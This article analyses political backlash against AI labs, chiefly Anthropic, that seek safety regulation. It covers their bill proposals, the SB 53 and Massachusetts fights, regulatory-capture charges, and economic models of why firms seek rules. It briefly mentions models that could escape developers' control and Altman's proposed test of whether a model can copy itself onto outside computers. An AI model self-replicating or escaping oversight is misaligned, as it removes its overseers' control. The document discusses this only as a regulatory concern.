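# Political backlash against AI labs that publicly advocate safety regulation

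## What have AI labs asked governments to do, and what counts as backlash?

An AI lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google, through its research arm Google DeepMind. Since 2023 several labs have publicly asked governments to regulate them, mostly arguing that future models could help someone build a biological weapon or break into critical computer systems, or could escape their developers' control. Critics reply that the labs want rules their smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Some officials have attacked particular labs, and opponents have tied Anthropic to the Democratic Party. Anthropic has asked for the most regulation and been attacked the most, so most of the evidence concerns one company and can't be generalized to all labs.

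### Asking for rules as a business activity

Companies asked for rules long before AI, and business scholars have names for this. In a 1995 article, David Baron, an economist at Stanford's business school, argued that managers should plan the market and nonmarket components of a company's strategy together. The market component covers dealings with customers, suppliers and competitors. The nonmarket component covers dealings with governments, activists, the press and the public, who can change the terms on which a company trades without buying from it. Scholars now call the second component nonmarket strategy, and use "corporate political activity" for the part aimed at government.

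*Political Markets and Regulatory Uncertainty*, a 2012 article by Kingsley, Vanden Bergh and Bonardi that builds on Baron, treats regulation as something people trade. Companies, consumers and activist groups demand it, and legislators, regulators, executives and courts supply it in exchange for votes, money and information. The article's account of opponents matters most for AI labs. Opponents who worry about costs, typically other firms, care about narrow provisions and will usually bargain. Ideological opponents are better at rousing the public and last longer, and the issue tends to become partisan. Kingsley and colleagues expect regulation to be least predictable for a company that faces ideological opponents while few politicians compete for power.

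A lab can press its case in several ways, some more visible to outsiders than others. Speeches, testimony and essays are public and require little commitment. Endorsing a bill ties the company to specific text. A company can also write the text itself, as Anthropic did in 2026 with a draft federal bill that later leaked. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that federal policymakers had wanted to see the company's ideas in bill form and that Anthropic had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Lobbying, meaning direct contact with legislators and their staff, mostly happens out of public view. Companies can also spend money on elections. In the US, this money flows largely through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited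 sums but may not coordinate that spending with candidates.

### Who asked for what

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which reforms they would make if they were in charge, Altman named three, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. A new agency would license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license. Models would have to pass specific safety tests before release, such as a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Independent experts would audit compliance. Altman also wanted a high threshold for these rules, with a different framework for start-ups, open-source projects and individual researchers. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing power used in training,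 but that one based on dangerous capabilities would be more accurate.

Senator Dick Durbin called the hearing historic and said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them." But companies already disagreed about what regulation should look like. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified alongside Altman, wanted rules for risky uses of AI but saw no need for a new agency.

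Altman's emphasis had changed by his next appearance, at a May 2025 hearing about beating China. Fortune (2025) reported that he now stressed to largely friendly lawmakers that American AI should not be "slowed down" by ill-considered regulation.

The first big fight over a bill came between the two hearings. California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. According to an account that Longterm Wiki reposts, Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, as did prominent congressional Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI start-ups, also opposed it. Anthropic pushed for amendments, got some, and then gave the bill lukewarm support. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on August 21, 2024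 that the new version's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that the company was not certain of this, according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Newsom vetoed the bill the following month. The fight does not seem to have been partisan, since the bill's author, the governor who vetoed it and several of its best-known opponents were all Democrats.

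Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, a lighter bill that requires developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it as "a solid path" to thoughtful governance, and Newsom signed it that September. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed, and Anthropic lists both among the laws it has advocated. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that these state bills show an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, even as the federal government has actively opposed state efforts to regulate frontier AI.

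OpenAI, which had fought SB 1047, had also moved toward these laws by June 2026. On June 2 it published a federal blueprint proposing that Congress write SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 into national law, an approach it called "reverse federalism". *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on the blueprint, notes that Altman met congressional leaders the same week.

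Anthropic published its own proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, the same month, and asked for much more. The obligations would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research (Anthropic, 2026). Those developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and regularly hire an independent evaluator to publish a review of their risk claims. Fines would scale with global revenue. Above all, Anthropic wants the government to be able to "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. It did not settle on a mechanism. One option is an agency that bans further releases until the developer corrects a violation, and another is an agency that must first persuade a court.

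The framework also put Anthropic at odds with President Trump over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Trump wanted Congress to override state AI rules. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported on June 10 that Anthropic had asked Congress not to do so without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks.

The labs disagreed over specific legislation in Massachusetts, where the state Senate passed an economic development bill containing AI provisions in July 2026. The amendment that added outside evaluations of AI models, *Senate No. 3224* (Massachusetts Senate, 2026), would require a large developer to hire an auditor every year to check its compliance with the law, much as Illinois already does. The developer would also have to hire an outside evaluator at least once every 120 days to judge how dangerous its models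 are. The evaluator would have access to the most capable models and would publish the findings. The state could not use those findings to halt development, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026).

Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country." It also paid for a poll, MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026), which found 75% of 1,264 registered voters in favor of the package and 13% against. The poll was scheduled for publication three days before the date on the amendment. Parts of the amendment closely resemble Anthropic's framework. For example, both would have the evaluator assess "the appropriateness and materiality of any redactions" in the developer's risk report. The framework came out a month earlier, so the amendment probably borrowed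 from it, though both texts may draw on an earlier draft.

Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work, told Ryan that inconsistent state rules don't make anyone safer. "It just means confusion," he said. He likened the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it every few months. OpenAI also argued that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect against the risks lawmakers fear. In August it wrote to the legislators negotiating the final bill and asked them to copy Illinois, and it later said it wanted independent assessments handled federally. Google objected that no testing standards exist yet, which leaves both results and compliance uncertain. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), a newsletter's digest of reporting by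 The Information, describes both positions. Safety groups sided with Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

Anthropic concedes Google's factual point, writing in its framework that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist." The companies disagree about what to do about that. Anthropic would require evaluations now, partly so that the demand helps a profession of evaluators develop. The bill had been in a conference committee since July 30 and was still there in early December 2026. Mendelsohn (2026) explains in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the House version has no AI provisions and that the whole bill dies if the two chambers can't agree by January 5, 2027.

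OpenAI once proposed a licensing agency but now favors a uniform national version of the milder state laws. Google accepts less regulation than Anthropic wants and disputes whether the tests are ready. In 2025, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz both began funding super PACs that back candidates who favor light regulation of AI.

### Three kinds of backlash

Much of this record is ordinary political disagreement, such as OpenAI writing to a committee against a bill that Anthropic supports, or a president wanting one national rule instead of fifty state ones. Backlash here means harm to a lab because it publicly advocated regulation, and it comes in three kinds.

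**Retaliation** is the use of official power to harm a company because of a position it took. Only people who hold public power can retaliate, such as a president, an agency head, a procurement officer, or a state attorney general, though rivals and investors can urge them to. An official who only insults a lab on social media has criticized it rather than retaliated, unless the insult carries a threat.

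**The charge of regulatory capture** against AI labs is usually about their motives, and people usually make it before any regulation exists. Regulatory capture itself is regulation that comes to serve the regulated companies at the public's expense. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the charge against Anthropic in October 2025. The charge comes from two opposite directions, and a lab can face both in the same month. Investors in smaller companies complain that the proposed rules are so heavy that only the largest companies could comply. Safety advocates complain that the rules are too light and suit the company that drafted them. Mowshowitz, who wants much stricter regulation, wrote of a clause in Anthropic's leaked draft that "this looks like choosing to prioritize their business interests."

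**Partisan coding** is the process by which the public and politicians come to see a company or policy as belonging to one party. An official's attack, a rival's campaign advertisement, or the lab's own donations and hires can start it, even if nobody intends it. It is complete only when voters and legislators judge the policy by its party label instead of its merits. For a lab that wants laws, this is potentially the most damaging of the three, because a bill may then lose votes from people who don't object to its contents.

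### The problem of cause

An official who punishes a lab that has been asking for regulation may be reacting to something else the lab has done, such as turning down contract terms, taking customers from rivals, employing people with political pasts, or publishing alarming results about its own products.

Backlash against a lab's policy requests is hardest to separate from reactions to its alarming results, because the two tend to appear in the same document. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the June 2026 summary of its framework, Anthropic supported its call for a power to block models by reporting that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. That month the Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models. This could be punishment of a troublesome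 company, but an official who simply believed Anthropic's report would do roughly the same thing. The administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*, which a grudge against Anthropic alone would not explain. A grudge is still possible, since OpenAI received a request to wait while Anthropic received a restriction.

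Timing is weaker evidence of backlash than it seems. Anthropic published a framework in June, backed a state bill in July and was defending a draft federal one in October, so almost any hostile act in 2026 would have followed some piece of advocacy within weeks. It would be better to compare the target with a lab that resembles it in everything except the advocacy, or with one that refused the same contract terms but kept quiet about regulation, though a close match is unlikely with only a handful of labs in the world. Stated reasons and internal records can be decisive where they exist, especially messages or sworn testimony in which officials explain a decision to one another rather than to the press. The scope and duration of a measure also matter. A restriction that answers a real security problem should reach other companies with the same problem and end once the company fixes it. If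 it does neither, the stated reason looks weaker.

Testing for partisan coding calls for surveys that ask Republicans and Democrats the same question before and after a lab becomes prominent, or experiments that tell a random half of respondents that the lab supports a bill and then compare the two halves. The Massachusetts poll can't show partisan coding because it was conducted once, in one state, and its published summary doesn't break down the results by party.

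When critics accuse a lab of regulatory capture, it is usually clear that they are reacting to its advocacy, because the accusation is about that advocacy by definition. The points to check are whether the accusation is true and whether the critic would make it against any company that asked for the same rule. A venture capitalist whose portfolio would bear the rule's costs has an obvious motive to make the accusation, but it may still be true.

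## When does a company profit from rules that bind it?

Most rules cost money to obey, so a company that seeks one for profit must expect a gain that outweighs the cost. Economists have described several ways this can happen, and some fit AI better than others. Critics of the labs usually point to one of them, saying that big labs want rules because rules hurt their competitors more. In the best-developed model of that idea, hurting competitors more is not enough to make a rule profitable.

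### Industries that go looking for regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. The state has a power to coerce people that private firms lack, and an industry can use that power to collect subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) or fix prices.

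Stigler thought industries usually prefer barriers against competitors to cash subsidies, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. The import quota on oil cost Americans about $5 billion a year in higher prices. On paper, $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry, but existing refiners would have had to share it with every new one. Voters put up with such policies because each of them loses too little to bother learning about them, while the industry has enough at stake to bring a political party votes and money.

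People now trace the idea of regulatory capture to this article, but Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in it. His evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s, states where trucks competed more closely with railroads set tighter weight limits on trucks, as he predicted. But when he tried to explain why some states licensed occupations such as barbering and dentistry earlier than others, more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant. An essay in ProMarket calls the words "as a rule" the article's most obvious overclaim.

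Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes a softer version defended by Sam Peltzman, another economist in this tradition, in which a rule can make people safer and still shelter established firms. Large drug companies can afford much more easily than small innovators to prove to the Food and Drug Administration that a drug is safe and effective, and the bank rules that Congress passed in 2010 drove many small banks out of business. If that is right, a rule that would help large labs isn't necessarily bad.

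Stigler also noted a point that critics of large companies tend to leave out: small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so they often get favorable terms. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily consumption and the largest only 3.8%.

### Hurting the competition

Stigler mostly wrote about whole industries, but rules can also help some firms in an industry and hurt others. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) showed how one firm can gain from a measure that raises everyone's production costs. They contrasted this with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its competitor gives up. Raising a competitor's costs doesn't require a loss, and it is profitable even if the competitor survives. A competitor with higher costs sells less, so the dominant firm can immediately charge more or take a larger share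 of the market. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard that shuts out competitors but costs the dominant firm almost nothing.

In Salop and Scheffman's model, one dominant firm competes with many small ones. A costly rule benefits the dominant firm if it raises the price at which the firm can sell its current output by more than it raises the firm's average cost. The price depends on the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit), so the ideal rule for the dominant firm raises that cost a lot and its own average cost only a little. The gain shrinks when customers can easily go without the product. Salop and Scheffman also found that an entire industry can profit from a cost increase that falls equally on every firm, provided that newcomers can't easily enter and customers have few alternatives.

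### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle joined the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 expecting to teach regulators some economics. He found that many of them already knew it, and that some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. He explained why in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), when he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. Baptists support laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers support the same laws because they can sell liquor illegally while legal sellers are closed. Politicians can defend these laws publicly on moral grounds and also win the bootleggers' gratitude.

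Yandle's follow-up, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), added that a lasting rule needs both groups, and that bootleggers care more about a rule's details than its principle. They would back a ban on Sunday alcohol sales but never a ban on Sunday drinking. Yandle therefore looked for clauses that suggested bootleggers' influence, such as stricter standards for new plants than for existing ones, or a required technology that some firms already use or have patented. The 1977 Clean Air Act required costly scrubbers (equipment that cleans exhaust gas) at every new coal-fired power plant, even one that burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, as did interests tied to high-sulfur eastern coal, which would otherwise have lost sales to cleaner western coal.

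The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favors limited government, applies the theory to AI and casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. But a lab such as Anthropic makes the moral argument itself. Yandle had seen this too, writing that after the 1997 Kyoto climate agreement the bootleggers started to "show up in Baptist costumes". Corn growers, for example, defended their ethanol subsidy as a climate policy. We can't tell from Yandle's theory whether a particular company believes its own moral argument, which is the main thing people disagree about in Anthropic's case.

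### How large an advantage does a company need?

Amanda Kennard, in *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020), built a model of why some companies lobby for climate rules that raise their own costs. Two firms, A and B, make the same product, and each decides how much to produce. The market price is α minus their total output, where α measures the strength of demand. Regulation of strictness r adds r/F to a firm's cost per unit, where F is the firm's readiness to comply, which Kennard calls "green capital". The added cost per unit is a quarter as much for a firm with F = 4 as for a firm with F = 1.

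Each firm chooses the output that earns it the most, given what the other produces. For firm A, that is half of what remains when you subtract B's output and A's own unit cost from α:

q(A) = (α − q(B) − r/F(A)) / 2

B's equation is the mirror image. Solving the two together gives

q(A) = (α + rγ) / 3, where γ = 1/F(B) − 2/F(A)

A's profit per unit equals its output, so its total profit is its output squared, (α + rγ)²/9. Stricter regulation therefore helps A when γ is positive and hurts it when γ is negative. The term 1/F(B) reflects B's extra cost, which raises the price and so helps A. The term 2/F(A) is A's own extra cost, which counts double. A therefore gains only if F(A) is more than twice F(B).

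Here is what happens with α = 10. The first column has no regulation, and the other two have r = 2.

| | No rule | F is 4 for A, 1 for B | F is 1.5 for A, 1 for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's extra cost per unit | 0 | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| B's extra cost per unit | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Market price | 3.33 | 4.17 | 4.44 |
| A's profit | 11.1 | 13.4 | 9.7 |
| B's profit | 11.1 | 4.7 | 6.0 |

When A is four times as ready as B, the price rises by 0.83 and A's costs rise by only 0.5, so A gains. When A is one and a half times as ready, the price rises by 1.11 and A's costs rise by 1.33, so A loses money, even though B loses far more. Someone who accuses a company of wanting a rule for this reason therefore has to show both that the rule would hurt its competitors more and that the company's advantage is large.

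The twofold requirement applies only to two firms. Kennard also works out the case of N firms where the rule binds only M, because the others are abroad. A firm then needs an F more than N/(M − 1) times the average F of the other bound firms (a harmonic average, which gives extra weight to the least prepared). With five firms, it needs more than 1.25 times that average if all five are bound, and more than 1.67 times if one is foreign. For an American lab with strong Chinese competitors, American rules are therefore a less attractive way to gain an advantage over rivals than they would be in a closed market.

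The appendix to *The Enemy of My Enemy* adds potential new competitors to the model and finds that even the less prepared of the two existing firms can favor slightly stricter regulation if the change is just enough to keep a newcomer out. This holds only if newcomers expect compliance to cost them more than it costs the existing firms.

The model also has a political stage, in which each firm offers a politician contributions that depend on how strict the rule is. The politician weighs the money against their own preferred level of regulation. If the politician sees no value in regulation, the firm that would benefit from it contributes nothing, while the firm that would lose still contributes to prevent it. The model therefore makes it harder to explain why a company would lobby for rules under a hostile government, unless the company is aiming at other officials, such as state legislators.

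### What the evidence from climate policy shows

Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest electric utility, opposed a renewable energy requirement that the state's voters approved in 2004. It then found that the requirement was much harder on its biggest competitors, which ran older, less efficient natural gas plants. Xcel met its own obligations easily and gained market share. In 2007 it joined the successful campaign for a stricter requirement.

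Kennard tested the idea more widely on the American Clean Energy and Security Act, a bill to cap carbon emissions and let companies trade permits, which passed the House of Representatives in 2009 and stalled in the Senate. She counted a firm as a supporter if it disclosed lobbying and had publicly backed the bill. She estimated how hard the bill would hit each firm's competitors from the share of them in areas with coal reserves or with power plants that burn a lot of coal.

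Firms whose competitors faced higher costs were more likely to lobby in favor. An increase of one standard deviation in either measure was associated with a rise of around 70% in the rate of support, from roughly 8 firms in a thousand to 14. Investors also seem to have expected some firms to benefit. Manufacturers' shares fell on average after the House vote, but in many industries a minority of firms gained.

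I would put moderate weight on this.

Kennard stresses that the results are correlations. The measure of support also can't separate a firm that worked hard for the bill from one that only issued a friendly statement. A firm's own location in coal country had no significant effect on its lobbying, which is hard to reconcile with the model, where a firm's own cost matters twice as much as its competitor's. Kennard suggests that other advantages, such as newer equipment, may make up for a bad location. The data may also be too crude, since they place firms by headquarters, and Kennard found that about 15% of a random sample of a hundred firms produced somewhere else entirely.

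### AI compliance is mostly a fixed cost

Kennard's formula assumes that regulation adds to the cost of each unit sold, as a carbon price does. But *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) describes very high fixed costs for training a model and very low costs for serving each additional user. Much of the compliance work is also a fixed cost, since a lab tests a model or writes a risk report once, whether a thousand people use the model or a billion. The cost of some duties, such as screening users' requests for signs of weapons development, grows with use, and the formula fits those better.

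The early work on raising rivals' costs concentrated on variable costs, as Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs*. Fixed costs, by contrast, affect the price only if a firm leaves the market or decides not to enter it. Take α = 10 again, and suppose that B pays 2 per unit for reasons unrelated to regulation while A pays nothing. A earns 16 and B earns 4. If a new reporting duty costs each of them 3, A drops to 13 and B to 1, so A has no reason to want the duty. If it costs each of them 5, B closes to avoid a loss, and A earns 25 − 5 = 20 as the only firm left. So a fixed cost is bad for the stronger firm until it is high enough to drive out the weaker one. Even then, the weaker firm could survive in AI, where investors often fund start-ups through years of losses.

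Fixed costs also weigh more on small firms. If testing and reporting cost $5 million a year, a lab with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it on compliance, and a start-up with $50 million spends 10%. *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (2023) simulates this effect. When fixed compliance costs triple from $200,000 to $600,000, a company with $2 million in revenue goes from an operating margin of 13% to a loss of 7%. For a company with $20 million in revenue, the same increase lowers the margin by only two percentage points. These figures are illustrative assumptions about companies that sell AI products, which are far smaller than the labs.

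According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which disputes the case against safety rules, opponents claim that such costs can be fatal for start-ups that depend on venture capital. Whether the costs are fatal depends on who has to comply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that compliance would be a small fraction of the cost of developing the most advanced models, and that only a few companies can train them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes a similar case for rules that apply only above a certain amount of computing power. It puts the computing cost of a training run at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, before salaries and other expenses. But computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold will gradually reach smaller developers.

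The labs' proposals generally exempt small companies, which removes most of the effect. If a rule applies only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue, the same $5 million cost is never more than 1% of revenue for any company that has to pay it. The rule could still hurt smaller labs that are about to cross the threshold, or a close competitor that has neglected safety work, but it would hardly hurt a ten-person start-up.

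A lab that must wait for an evaluator before it releases a model also loses sales during the delay, and the loss could be largest for whichever lab is ahead. Past lobbying gives some reason to doubt that technology companies seek barriers of this sort. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says they have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for them in recent decades, and have tended to exploit existing rules instead. The paper opposes a central AI regulator, so overstating this danger would have helped its argument.

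### Other reasons to ask for rules

A company can profit from regulation without hurting its competitors. One national law is cheaper to follow than fifty state laws, and a company might accept a fairly strict federal rule to avoid the state ones. A statute can also protect against lawsuits. Yandle argued in 1999 that polluters preferred federal regulation to the common law, under which somewhat unpredictable judges could shut a plant down. Similarly, a lab sued after an accident would like to be able to say in its defense that it had followed the law.

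A company may also back a mild law to head off a harsh one it sees coming. Specialists seem to worry more about this than about barriers to entry. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts, who were mainly concerned that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation with skewed priorities.

Rules can also help a company win and keep customers. Hospitals and banks can't easily judge whether a model is safe, so an official check may make them more willing to buy. An accident at one careless lab might frighten away other labs' customers too.

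Finally, the people who run a company may believe what they say about the danger and also think that if they slow down alone, a less careful competitor will overtake them. A rule that binds everyone lets them slow down without being overtaken.

These motives lead to different predictions about the text of a bill:

| Motive | Clauses the company should support | Clauses it should resist |
| --- | --- | --- |
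| Raising rivals' costs | Costly duties it already meets and competitors don't | Exemptions for competitors; duties that fall hardest on itself |
| One national rule | Preemption, even alongside fairly strict federal standards | State powers to add further requirements |
| Protection from liability | Compliance as a defense in court | New rights for victims to sue |
| Forestalling harsher law | Disclosure and self-assessment, while a tougher bill is a real threat | Licensing; government power to block a release |
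| Customer trust | Published audits, certificates, public incident reports | Costly duties that customers never see |
| Sincere concern about risk | Enforceable limits on dangerous models, including its own | Loopholes; preemption that replaces a strong rule with a weak one |

Several of these motives would lead a company to support the same rule. A lab would insist that a rule cover its competitors whether it wanted to burden them or feared their carelessness. Published audits suit a company that wants customers' trust and also one that wants its own claims checked. An exemption for small companies is only limited evidence against the motive of raising rivals' costs, because a bill may need the exemption to pass, given Stigler's point about the political strength of small firms.

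The clauses that reveal most about a company's motives are those that it could have left out and that burden it more than its competitors, such as a power to block releases, which would mostly affect the lab with the most capable model. Timing also helps, because a company that was heading off a harsher law should lose interest once the threat has gone, while one that is worried about the technology should stay interested. Most companies probably have more than one motive, so what they trade away in negotiations is also informative. A lab that asks for both outside evaluations and preemption, for instance, might have to choose between a bill with only the evaluations and one with only the preemption.

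## Does the regulatory capture charge fit what AI labs have asked for?

People began accusing AI labs of regulatory capture soon after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, objected that requiring a license to train models would concentrate power in a few companies. In June the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's story of the bootleggers and Baptists to AI in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. His bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if the government shielded a cartel of approved AI companies from start-ups and open-source software. That October Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because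 they would rather not compete with open source.

Delangue, Andreessen and Ng all had a stake in the outcome, since Delangue's company depends on open models and the other two invest in start-ups. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Kevin Wei and three colleagues questioned the sincerity of accusations that seemed to serve the accuser's interests, including Andreessen's and Delangue's. According to Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, Andreessen hired lobbyists to spread the false claim that researchers had worked out how models reach their answers.

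The charge reached the White House two years later, on October 14, 2025, when David Sacks wrote in reply to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported that Sacks also held Anthropic mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

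Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and had backed California's SB 53 only because Congress had not acted. He said a single federal standard would be better, and that simple rules with thresholds that protect start-ups could help everyone. He compared the law's disclosures to the labels on food and medicine. He also wanted AI to avoid the kind of restrictive rules that, in his view, nuclear power got because governments regulated in reaction to events.

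By August 2026 Sacks had left his White House post, and he repeated the charge during an argument that began on *All-In*, a podcast he co-hosts. The investor Gavin Baker said on the show that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense." According to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026), Sacks compared the regulator he thought Amodei wanted to the state offices that issue driver's licenses. He argued that AI models would wait in long queues for approval while Chinese companies faced no such constraint.

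Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to write proposals that slow down the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He pointed out that many of the rules it has backed exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models.

### The case against the labs

The critics' strongest argument concerns the long-term effects of regulation, and it can be right even if the first law is mild and the lab is sincere. The law review article *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) argues that laws written for one technology tend to entrench the companies that already lead it. Like Stigler, Dickinson expects the companies with the most at stake to have the most influence over the details. Regulators also know less than the companies do, so they depend on them for advice. Procedure then makes the rules hard to update, and early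 laws can lock in early designs. Thomas Metcalf, whom Dickinson cites, argued in the journal *AI & Society* in 2025 that AI safety rules are seriously at risk of capture. Dickinson would rather rely mainly on general law on fraud, negligence and contracts, which courts can apply to AI without creating a new agency that could be captured.

If Dickinson is right, Anthropic's motives hardly matter, because a sincere company would help create the same agency as a cynical one, and whichever companies were largest ten years later would have the most influence over it.

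*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns that smaller firms may be unable to comply once a fixed threshold reaches them. Even an exempt start-up, if it sells nationwide, has to pay a lawyer to confirm that it is exempt, and to check again whenever another state passes a law. The most charitable reading of Sacks's complaint about a state regulatory frenzy is probably that it refers to these legal costs.

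Some safety duties are also impossible for developers of open models. A company that runs its model on its own computers can watch for dangerous requests and block them. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, it usually can't monitor how people use it, and users can remove the safeguards. A rule that required monitoring would apply equally to all companies but would in practice rule out open release, which is the kind of release that most threatens labs that charge for access.

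Critics also say that labs use fear to sell their products. When a lab warns that its model can break into computer systems, it is also telling customers that the model is very good with software. The warning may also persuade them that the lab is the responsible one to buy from.

Baker's complaint is hard to reconcile with the regulatory capture charge. He blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI, and said the hostility had fed opposition to data centers and was making business difficult for AI companies. Both complaints can be true only if Amodei's warnings help his own lab and hurt the industry as a whole. Amodei denied that the warnings had caused the hostility. He blamed a lack of trust, and said the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

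The warnings could be good marketing and still be accurate. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that in 2026 the administration discussed having the government review powerful models before their release, an idea its officials had once mocked. Those officials did not share Anthropic's commercial motive, though a determined critic could answer that the labs had frightened them into considering the idea.

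### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 is the best test of the charge because Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly endorse the bill before it passed, and Sacks attacked Anthropic two weeks after Newsom signed it.

The law has two tiers. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A "large frontier developer" also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's guide to the signed law, confirms both numbers. The text of the law, the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), defines affiliates to include parent companies and companies under common control, so a small frontier developer counts as large if its parent's revenue is above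 the threshold.

Most of the duties apply to large developers. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), they must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The framework must cover topics such as cybersecurity, the use of outside assessors and the dangers of models used only inside the company. For each new frontier model, developers must summarize their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months. The law sets no safety standard for models to meet.

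A frontier developer with less revenue has far fewer duties. With each new model it must publish seven items: the developer's website and contact method, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers already routinely include most of this in their published documentation, which the law accepts as compliance. Companies in both tiers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, and must not punish employees who report serious dangers. A company that has never trained a model above 10^26 operations has no duties under these rules.

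The law seems unlikely to shut out start-ups. It creates a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give start-ups and researchers cheaper access to computing power, the resource they most lack, though the legislature has not yet funded the cluster.

The legislature's analysts estimated the state's costs but not the companies'. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) reports that the state's Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff. On companies' costs, there are only the two sides' claims. A coalition led by the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, called the duties "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing." The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, said the required safety protocols would place a "heavy administrative burden"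 on start-ups.

The Chamber was probably describing an earlier draft, because in its letter it also criticizes a threshold based on $100 million of computing costs, which the final bill doesn't use. The Assembly committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. Under the final version, companies with revenue below $500 million don't have to write the protocols.

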